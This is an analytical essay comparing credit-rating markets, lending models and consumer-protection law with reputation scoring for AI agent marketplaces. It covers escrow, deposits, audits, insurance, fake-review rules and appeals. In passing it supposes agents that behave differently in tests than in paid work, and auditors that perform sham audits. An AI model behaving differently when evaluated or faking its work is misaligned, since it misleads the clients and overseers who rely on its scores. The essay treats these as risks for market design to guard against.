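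This seems to have left some investors worse off. The banks that made the loans charged an interest margin over the base rate that was about 6% higher for each standard deviation increase in the cost of a downgrade. They also sold these loans on more often, and the extra return shrank within a year, so later investors received less compensation for the risk. S&P and Moody's later reached large settlements with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities, but Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the agencies' behaviour in the loan market changed afterwards.

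Competition between rating agencies appears to have raised ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, whose share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Where Fitch's share grew more, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and their ratings tracked bond yields less closely.

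S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one estimate, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. The ratio was 2.2 when Fitch's share was high. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the future income an agency could expect from a good reputation. This corresponds to a smaller premium *m* in the honesty condition for sellers.

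Fitch didn't enter industries at random, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. But Becker and Milbourn found no link between its growth and several measures of industry profits or borrowing, and company accounts predicted default at least as well where Fitch was strong. The question is still disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined Fitch's effect, weighing the view that competition inflates ratings against the view that agencies don't sacrifice their reputations by inflating them. The result may also depend on the new competitor. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained it.

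Manso and the critics of inflated ratings disagree about the effects of fees and competition. In Manso's model, a fee makes an accurate agency choose the better outcome, but paying clients in the loan market seem to get ratings that are too high. Competition can push ratings down in the model, but it seems to have pushed them up in the bond market. Much of the conflict arises because Manso's agencies compete to be accurate, while real ones also compete for clients.

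An inflated rating can still do some good. *Credit Ratings and Investments* (Bayona, Peia and Vlahu, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants decided whether to finance a firm that would choose a safer project if it raised enough money. In one version they also saw a rating, which was generous but never favourable to a firm that the agency expected to default at once. With ratings, more firms took the safer project and fewer took the risky one. A good rating mainly made participants more confident that others would invest, the kind of self-fulfilling effect Manso describes. But the agency in the experiment was a computer following a fixed rule, so no client could persuade it to inflate ratings further.

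A marketplace for agents could use later results to tell helpful leniency from inflation. Suppose a scoring service that takes fees from operators gives an agent a generous score of 85. If the agent succeeds 85% of the time with full resources, the score was accurate. If it succeeds only 76% of the time, the operator has bought access that the agent didn't earn. This test requires results that neither the operator nor the scoring service controls.

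### People without files

Some people have no consumer credit score, a cold-start problem that Manso's model leaves out. In the United States, credit bureaus keep records of people's borrowing, and scoring formulas turn those records into numbers that lenders use. Someone who has never borrowed usually has no record, and lenders may refuse to lend to them for that reason.

*Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025) gives the best current figures from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). In December 2020, 7.0 million adults (2.7%) had no credit record, and another 9.8% had a record that the formula couldn't score. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) puts the two groups at 7 million and 25 million people.

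These numbers are much lower than an older estimate, still widely cited, that 25.9 million adults had no credit record in 2010. The correct figure was 13.5 million, because the original data left out people whose records held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. Most of the people wrongly counted as having no record had one that couldn't be scored, so the correction mostly changed the explanation for their limited access to credit rather than showing that they had better access.

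The 9.8% with unscored records included 5.9% with no recent activity and 3.9% with too little history. An agent can also lose its standing through inactivity if its score quickly discounts old results, as Cairn's does.

### When a loan makes things worse

Lending more freely to people with little credit history can help them build a record, but a loan they can't repay damages it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) analysed this with a simple model in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. In their simulations, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repaying a loan and falls by 150 after a default. A loan therefore raises the score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two in three. If the bank earns $1 on a repaid loan and loses $4 on a default, it makes money on average only if that chance is above 80%.

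| Chance of repayment | Average change in borrower's score | Bank's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | $0.50 |
| 75% | +18.8 | −$0.25 |
| 60% | −15 | −$1.00 |

The loans in the middle row are the reason to lend more than a profit-seeking bank would. The loans in the bottom row hurt both the bank and the borrower, so lending can also go too far. As a bank lends to more of a group, the group's average score first rises and then falls, and it can end up lower than if the bank had made no loans.

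Liu and colleagues applied the model to about 300,000 credit scores from 2003 and compared lending rules for black and white borrowers. When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it gained on a repaid loan, requiring equal lending rates for both groups lowered the average score of black borrowers, but equalising the rates only among people who would repay did not. When the bank lost ten times as much, it lent more cautiously and neither rule lowered the average.

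These results depend on the assumed 75 and 150 points. The model also covers only one round of lending and assumes that a refusal doesn't change a person's score, so it leaves out the harm of never building a record. If a bank underestimates how reliably a group repays, lending more to that group is more likely to help.

Looking further ahead can strengthen the case for lending. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) models a lender that applies the same rule to borrowers again after their scores have changed. A fairer rule costs the lender something at first, but both sides can end up better off if approved borrowers return as better customers than they would have been after a rejection. With the numbers above, a borrower whose loan would just break even for the bank gains 30 points on average, so some loans that fall just short of breaking even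 may well be worth making.

But the lender can also appear to do better because borrowers are doing worse. A lender that counts its wrong decisions instead of its profits may make fewer of them when borrowers' finances collapse, because those borrowers are easier to judge correctly than ones who might or might not repay. Valdrighi and colleagues show that falling creditworthiness can reduce the lender's measured losses in this way. A marketplace that judged its scores by accuracy alone could similarly count it as progress when weak agents became reliably bad.

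The lesson is to match a new agent's early access to what it can probably do, because failing three difficult jobs would lower its Beta score from 0.50 to 0.20.

### Borrowing someone else's record

A person with a thin file can also build a record through someone else's account. In the United States, a cardholder can add another person as an authorised user, and the account's history may then appear on that person's credit file. Parents do this to help their children, but companies also sell places on strangers' accounts. The buyer often never gets to use the card, so the good history is no evidence of how the buyer handles debt.

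An operator with a well-rated agent could sell the same service by letting newcomers list that agent's jobs as their own. A newcomer that imported a record of 400 successes in 500 jobs would raise its Beta score from 0.50 to 0.80. Unlike someone who sells an account, the operator would keep the reputation and could rent it to many buyers at once. A marketplace can prevent this by crediting each job only to the agent that did the work, but it would have to find out which agent that was.

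### Errors and the right to dispute them

An error in an agent's record does the most damage when its score is near a threshold. Suppose a platform wrongly records some failures against the agent in the opening example, and its score drops from 85 to 79, below the threshold of 80 for full resources. With fewer resources, its success rate falls to 75%. If the platform finds the mistake after a few hundred more jobs, deleting the false failures won't bring the score back above 80, because most of the record now comes from the period with fewer resources. The platform would also have to restore the agent's full resources or exclude the jobs from that period from its score.

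In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute errors in their credit reports. The credit bureau must investigate, normally within 30 days, and correct or delete anything it can't verify. People can also complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The CFPB (2025) says that relief for people who complained after apparently using the dispute procedure is most often non-monetary, such as a change to the report. The change may correct the report, but it doesn't refund the extra interest a person paid or give them the loan they were denied.

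The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts about 6,635,400 complaints in 2025. Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that this was more than twice the 2024 total and that 5.8 million of the complaints, or 88%, were about credit or consumer reporting.

The 5.8 million complaints are not a count of errors. One person can complain several times, and WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports that the CFPB itself calls the system "overwhelmed by fictitious claims". Consumer advocates suspect that the bureau wants to discourage complaints, and its latest proposal would cut the team that handles them by 40% from its size in early 2025.

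AI has made it harder to separate true complaints from false ones. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), another law firm's review, notes that people now use tools like ChatGPT to draft complaints, and that credit bureaus' software rejects batches that share common phrases. A person with a real error in their credit report could have their complaint rejected because its wording resembles that of many others.

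Agent markets would probably reach this point sooner, because an operator's software could dispute every bad rating automatically. If operators disputed 5% of the 911,582 ratings on the public registries and each review cost $10, the reviews would cost about $456,000 in total, far more than it cost to write all the ratings. Charging a fee for each dispute would reduce the number of disputes but also discourage small operators with genuine complaints.

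### How far the comparison holds

Credit scoring most closely resembles agent scoring in its use of automatic thresholds. A loan contract that raises the interest rate when the borrower's rating falls to a certain level works much like software that rejects every agent scoring below 80, because both apply regardless of why the score fell. The software may be stricter, since a bank can agree to renegotiate a loan.

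Credit ratings are also a close parallel when many parties rely on the same score. A downgrade can set off triggers in all of a company's loan contracts at once. Similarly, an agent could lose access to ten marketplaces within a minute if they all used the same score and threshold. This risk is still mostly hypothetical for agents, because readers of the public registries calculate their own scores, but it would grow if one scoring service became the standard.

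The comparison with credit scoring is weaker because agents can produce results much faster than borrowers do. The credit data that Liu and colleagues used took 18 to 24 months to show who had defaulted, whereas an agent that finishes one job a minute produces 1,000 results in about 17 hours. Inflated scores should therefore become apparent much sooner, at least where the results are easy to check. A collapse would also happen faster, and could be over before a person had looked at it.

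Agents also lack the bankruptcy and consumer laws that limit the harm from failure for companies and people. Bankruptcy courts divide a failed company's assets among its creditors, and US law removes most negative entries from a person's credit report after seven years. An agent's bad rating on a blockchain can stay there permanently. But closing an agent destroys much less than closing a company, because the operator can reuse the software. Manso's loss of 10% of asset value therefore doesn't apply to agents. In the opening example, the loss from the lower score is ten extra failures in every hundred jobs.

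The most useful difference between borrowers and software agents is that agents can be copied. A bank can't observe how the same borrower would have done at a lower interest rate, but a platform can run two copies of an agent on the same test jobs, one with full resources and one without. With about 1,000 jobs per copy, the platform would measure success rates near 85% and 75% for the agent in the opening example, and could then decide whether the extra resources were worth their cost. This would work only if the operator supplied a faithful copy and the agent behaved in the test as it does in paid work.

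## What can protect a market when reputation is not enough, and who answers for the scores?

Instead of relying on an agent's record, a client can hold back payment, demand a deposit, check the work, or make sure it can recover its losses afterwards. Each of these safeguards takes money or effort and keeps some honest sellers out.

| Safeguard | What it needs | Main cost | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|---|
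| Escrow | someone to decide whether the job is done | the decision and delayed payment | sellers who can't cover their costs in advance |
| Deposit | proof of cheating | money tied up until the client can find out | operators with little capital |
| Direct checking | a test that costs less than the damage it prevents | testing every job or a sample | sellers whose work is hard to test |
| Independent audit of the agent | a competent auditor that the operator can't sway | a fixed fee for each version | operators with few jobs |
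| Insurance | data on past losses | a premium above the expected loss | newcomers and unusual jobs |
| Legal liability | a known operator with assets | investigations and lawsuits | anonymous operators |

### Escrow and deposits

In escrow, a third party holds the client's payment until the agent has done the work. Mao and colleagues describe ERC-8183, an Ethereum proposal from March 2026 that gives every job a client, a provider and an evaluator. Its proposers say agents had already traded over $3 million on one platform without escrow or any check on the work, though nobody has audited that figure.

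Escrow depends on an evaluator that judges work accurately. The auditor in the earlier example charges $11 and can do a careful audit for $10 or a sham one for nothing. If the evaluator rejects a share *q* of sham audits, a sham earns 11 × (1 − *q*) dollars on average, while a careful audit earns $1 if accepted. The evaluator must therefore reject at least ten in eleven shams (91%) for careful audits to earn at least as much as shams. If it also rejects more than one in eleven careful audits, they lose money on average.

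A deposit can make up for a weaker evaluator, because the seller stands to lose more than the price. Suppose cheating gains *g*, the client can prove it with probability *p*, and the seller then forfeits a deposit *D*. Cheating brings in *g* − *pD* on average, so it doesn't pay if

*D* > *g*/*p*

With a gain of $10 and a 25% chance of proof, the deposit must be over $40. If the client also gets its $11 back, a deposit over $29 is enough. The warrants in the TruthMarketTwin experiments were deposits of this kind.

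The deposit has to stay in place until the client can find out about the cheating. At 10% interest a year, tying up $40 for a day costs the auditor about a cent. A hidden security hole might well require a deposit of 90 days, which costs 99 cents, nearly all of the auditor's $1 profit.

Mistaken verdicts are a bigger problem. If the evaluator condemns a share *f* of careful audits, honest sellers sometimes lose their deposits too, and the deposit needed to deter cheating must exceed *g*/(*p* − *f*). With *p* = 25% and *f* = 2.5%, that is just over $44. An honest auditor then loses an average of about $1.11 per job to mistaken verdicts, more than it earns. In this example, no deposit works unless the evaluator condemns fewer than about 2.3% of careful audits.

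Deposits work best when cheating leaves clear proof, such as a bug fix that fails an agreed test. Whether an auditor looked hard enough for holes is a matter of judgement, and whoever decides is again a rater, open to the same bias, carelessness and private deals, but with more money at stake. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents post a bond before taking high-consequence tasks and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds that they acted maliciously or negligently. They acknowledge that AI judges would need strict performance tests and protection from manipulation. The lost bond would go either to the harmed party or to an insurance pool. Only the first option gives clients a reason to complain falsely.

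Deposits suit large jobs because the cost of proving that an agent cheated doesn't shrink with the price. On a $10,000 job, a $100 review adds 1% to the cost. If reviews catch 80% of cheating and an agent could gain the full price by cheating, the deposit must exceed $12,500 to deter it. On a one-cent payment, even a $1 review costs a hundred times the price, so the marketplace could review only a sample. Reviewing one payment in 1,000 would add an average of 10% to the price, and the deposit would have to exceed $10 even if reviews caught all the cheating in the sample.

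A provider could expect to gain $10 by cheating about 1,000 times before a review caught it, so it could post that $10 once to cover all its small sales. But the median agent with traceable payments on Base had received only 70 cents in its lifetime. A fast agent could also make thousands more sales before the review was finished.

At the other extreme, an auditor that could exploit a hole in the $10 million contract might gain the full $10 million. If the chance of proving the theft were 25%, the deposit would have to exceed $40 million, which no auditor would post for a $100 fee. The client would do better to limit what the auditor could steal, for example by having it examine the contract before any money goes in.

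### Checking, certifying and insuring

For work without an automatic test, checking usually means paying someone to do part of it again. If two auditors each miss 40% of flaws and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 16%. If both run on the same model, they may miss the same flaws, so the second audit may find very little that the first did not.

An independent audit of the agent itself spreads the cost over many jobs. A $5,000 audit adds $1 per job for an agent with 5,000 jobs and $100 for one with 50. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to earn a certificate showing that they resist attacks before they enter the market, and to renew it as the tests improve. They warn that safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so careless rivals could undercut certified agents unless clients pay more for certification. A certificate also covers only the version the auditor examined,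 and an auditor paid by operators has the same reason to be lenient as a credit rating agency.

Insurance pays for the damage, which escrow and most deposits don't. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an auditor misses a security hole and a thief empties the $10 million contract, the premium has to be at least $10,000 to cover the expected loss, a hundred times a $100 audit fee. Insurers also rely on their customers' losses being mostly unrelated. If 1,000 insured agents share a model with the same flaw, the insurer could face 1,000 claims in a day. An insurer would probably ask for an agent's record before quoting a premium, so the cold-start problem would remain, with newcomers paying higher premiums.

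Legal liability doesn't require anyone to set money aside in advance, but the client has to find the operator, prove its case and collect. A company with $1,000 in the bank can't repay $10 million, even if a court orders it to. A one-cent purchase is also not worth suing over, though a regulator can act for thousands of small victims at once.

*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), states that a business is as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. Fines for breaking consumer law can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. The guidance, which the law firm Cooley (2026) dates to 9 March, concerns businesses that deal with consumers, so it doesn't settle who pays when one company's agent hires another's. In November the CMA (2026) added that the terms of personal AI agents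 shouldn't surprise customers about who is responsible when something goes wrong. It said that Meta had made the terms of its Muse agent fairer after talks with the CMA.

### Guarantees change the sellers too

Reputation is worth less to buyers when a marketplace promises refunds. Suppose 2% of sales go wrong for sellers with a quality badge and 6% for sellers without one. On a $100 item, the badge is worth $4 to a buyer who would lose the full price if the sale went wrong. If the buyer would get a refund and lose only $10 worth of time, that value falls to 40 cents.

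*Reputation and Regulations*, a 2016 study by Xiang Hui and colleagues, found this effect on eBay. After eBay introduced buyer protection, the premium buyers paid for a reputation badge fell. Sellers' quality still rose and more weak sellers left, even though the smaller premium could have weakened the incentive for good work. The study estimates that protection raised total welfare by 2.9%.

In China, a guarantee seems to have had the opposite effect. In *More Trusting, Less Trust?*, Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013) studied Eachnet, a site modelled on eBay. From October 2001, Eachnet refunded cheated buyers up to 3,000 yuan, which covered almost every sale. In September 2002, it cut the limit to 1,000 yuan and stopped covering the first 100 yuan of each loss.

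Cai and colleagues used these differences between prices to separate the effect of protection from Eachnet's rapid growth. Where protection was more generous, sellers got fewer positive ratings and more official warnings, fewer listings ended in a sale, and there were fewer sellers and listings. They argue that protected buyers are willing to pay more, and that higher prices attract dishonest sellers more than honest ones. Warnings may have risen partly because buyers complained more when a complaint could bring a refund. The prospect of a refund explains the fall in positive ratings less well, because ratings played no part in refund claims.

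The two markets may differ because of who paid for refunds. Eachnet covered them itself, and guilty sellers weren't fined, only warned, and were expelled after three warnings. eBay can generally recover a refund from the seller. If this explains the difference, a marketplace for agents should take refunds out of the operator's deposit. Identity checks alone wouldn't be enough, since Eachnet already checked every trader's government ID.

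### The power of a dominant scorer

A dominant scorer can have a great deal of performative power. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define it as

*P* = the largest value, over all changes *f* the firm could make, of the average distance between *z* and *z*(*f*)

Here *z* describes a participant now and *z*(*f*) describes the same participant after change *f*. The average runs over all participants.

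Suppose agent α gets 60 jobs a month and β gets 40. One change to the scoring formula would make that 50 and 50, an average change of 10 jobs per agent. Another would make it 30 and 70, an average change of 30. If no other change to the formula would have a larger effect, the scorer's power is 30 jobs. If half the buyers, chosen at random, used a different scorer, that power would fall to 15.

The result depends on what *z* measures, because a scorer may have great power over which agents get hired but little over how well they work. But an investigator doesn't need to know the market's boundaries, its prices or the scorer's motives. Because *P* is a maximum, the measured effect of any one change gives a lower limit on it, and an experiment that shows buyers slightly different scores could measure such an effect.

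Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm can gain little by steering people instead of just predicting them if its performative power is low. When that power is high, the firm may profit from making participants easier to predict. For instance, a dominant scorer could reward agents that take only routine jobs, which would make its scores more accurate but leave clients with unusual jobs without help.

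Outside options limit this power. If a good score on the main marketplace is worth $1,000 a month to an operator and the next best marketplace would bring in $900, the operator will spend at most $100 a month to satisfy the main one's formula. This is another reason to let operators take their records with them.

The decisions of two competing firms with interchangeable services can still have an effect, even though the firms have no performative power under the earlier result. They lack this power because competition has already pushed both to the lowest threshold they can sustain, leaving no slack to exploit. The result also assumes that participants choose the firm. An agent can choose its marketplace, but not which scorer a buyer consults, so competition between scorers may protect agents much less. If the firms collude, for example because they share owners, they regain a monopoly's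 power. Scoring services that all bought their ratings of agents from one supplier could have much the same effect.

### Who should run the scores?

With one public registry, everyone can inspect the same evidence and no company can withhold an operator's record. ERC-8004 partly achieves this, but it doesn't check its ratings. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter version in *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*. Authorised regulators would run the system, and every agent would need a certified identity and sign its records. Software would settle disputes, confiscate offenders' deposits and revoke their permissions. Hu and colleagues point out that a signature shows who submitted a record, not that the record is true. The design would also concentrate power, because the same regulators would investigate, score and exclude agents, and a mistake could shut an agent out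 of the whole market.

Competing private scorers spread that power and can serve buyers with different needs. But competition could also inflate scores, since credit rating agencies seem to have given more generous ratings as they competed for paying clients. Buyers could pay for the scores instead, but each would prefer to let others pay and copy the result.

A platform that scores its own sellers has the best data, because it sees the payments, refunds and complaints. It can also hold money in escrow. But it earns fees on sales, which gives it a reason to overlook faults in its busiest agents. It may also run its own agents that compete with the ones it scores.

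The most promising arrangement is probably to separate the record of an agent's jobs from the score. Platforms would confirm that a job took place and how it ended, operators could take those confirmations elsewhere, and several scorers would interpret them. No scorer could then keep rivals out by owning the data. But an error in the shared record would reach every scorer, so correcting errors would matter more.

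### What the law already covers

Faking reviews for human customers is clearly illegal in the United States, where a specific rule on consumer reviews took full effect in October 2024. The Federal Trade Commission's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), a letter the agency uses to warn companies, reproduces the rule. A business may not write, buy or sell reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, used the product or had the experience described. It also may not pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. Under the rule, buying a review includes giving another review in exchange, so a group that trades false praise could break the rule without exchanging money.

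The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. If a court counted each fake review as a separate violation, the penalty for 1,000 could reach $53 million, whereas writing 1,000 ratings on Base costs about $2.70.

Enforcement has been slow. In December 2025 the law firm DLA Piper (2025) counted ten warning letters and one case alleging a breach of the rule. In May 2026 the government sued Premium Home Service, a home-repair business. The Department of Justice alleges that the company created over 15,000 fake business profiles, and the FTC alleges that made-up five-star reviews diluted real customers' one-star reviews. The government is seeking civil penalties under the rule, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*.

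It is less clear whether the rule covers ratings that agents give each other. It defines a review as an evaluation by a consumer or purported consumer, and its definitions don't specify whether a company that hires an auditor counts as a consumer. The rule probably covers an operator whose bots pose as satisfied human customers, but it may not cover an agent that openly rates another company's agent. The FTC can still use its general power over deceptive practices, as it did before the rule existed against trampoline sellers who ran supposedly independent review sites.

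UK regulators expect more of websites that host reviews than the American ban on fake reviews, which exempts sites that merely host them. Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, writes for the CMA that businesses hosting or using reviews should have effective systems to prevent misleading content. In October 2026 the CMA still had five open investigations into misleading reviews, including those of Just Eat and the review company Feefo. A public blockchain has no obvious host, so the duty might fall on the websites that display its ratings, but this is unsettled.

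The EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation requires marketplaces to state the main factors that determine a seller's ranking and why those factors matter more than others, though they don't have to publish the algorithm. The regulation covers platforms through which businesses sell to consumers, so a marketplace where companies' agents hire each other seems to fall outside it. The European Commission proposed repealing the regulation in November 2025.

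### When an agent's score is also a person's

Credit-reporting and social-scoring laws protect people, not software, so a score for a large company's agent is very unlikely to fall under them. It is harder to say whether they cover the score of an agent run by one person, alone and under their own name, who runs no others.

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act covers information about an individual's creditworthiness, character or "general reputation" when a reporting agency supplies it for decisions about credit, insurance, employment and some similar purposes. A client that checks an agent's debugging score before hiring it is assessing a service. If a bank bought the same score to decide on the owner's personal loan, the case for applying the Act would be much stronger. It is unclear how courts would treat the cases in between.

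The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that score people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. Refusing an agent audit work because its past audits were poor would probably be lawful, but refusing its owner a flat for the same reason looks much more like the banned practice. A simple formula such as the Beta score may not count as an AI system, whereas a language model that reads comments and produces a score would.

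EU data protection law probably reaches further, because it covers any information about an identifiable person. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. People generally have a right to contest such decisions and to have a human review them. Linking every agent to its legal owner is the strongest defence against whitewashing, but it would therefore also bring many sole traders' scores under these rules.

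### Explanation, appeal and expiry

An operator can't contest a score without knowing what went into it. The most useful explanation is how much each entry changes the score. If an agent has 95 successes in 100 jobs and disputes three of its five failures, its Beta score is 0.94 with those three counted and 0.97 with them removed. A scorer can disclose this without revealing how it detects fake accounts.

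Appeals can bias the scores if only operators make them, because operators won't contest undeserved praise. Suppose an agent has 80 good ratings (20 of them false) and 20 bad ones (five of them false). Removing only the false bad ratings raises its share of good ratings from 80% to 84%, while removing all the false ratings leaves it at 80%. The scorer should therefore check a sample of good ratings whenever it reviews bad ones. Someone other than the rater has to decide the appeal, and a limit on appeals per operator would help prevent a flood of automated disputes like the one now reaching US credit bureaus.

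A permanent ledger makes correction harder. On ERC-8004, if the rater doesn't revoke a rating, a successful appeal changes the score only if the scorer reads the operator's reply and acts on it. Hu and colleagues keep the raw records in an ordinary database and store one combined cryptographic fingerprint on the blockchain for every 128 records. The fingerprint makes later tampering detectable without revealing the contents. Regulators could delete a false record, keeping only its own fingerprint, and the other 127 would still be checkable. But the design also records penalties on the blockchain, so a wrongful penalty would stay there and regulators would have to add an entry cancelling it.

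How long a record should last depends on what it is evidence of. Records of failures caused by a model the operator has since replaced can expire quickly, because they are weak evidence of the agent's current ability. Proven fraud is evidence about the operator, so a record of it should outlast any change of software. If the discount factor were 0.95, a fraud finding would have to keep the $11 auditor out of work for at least 15 periods to deter it from a sham audit.
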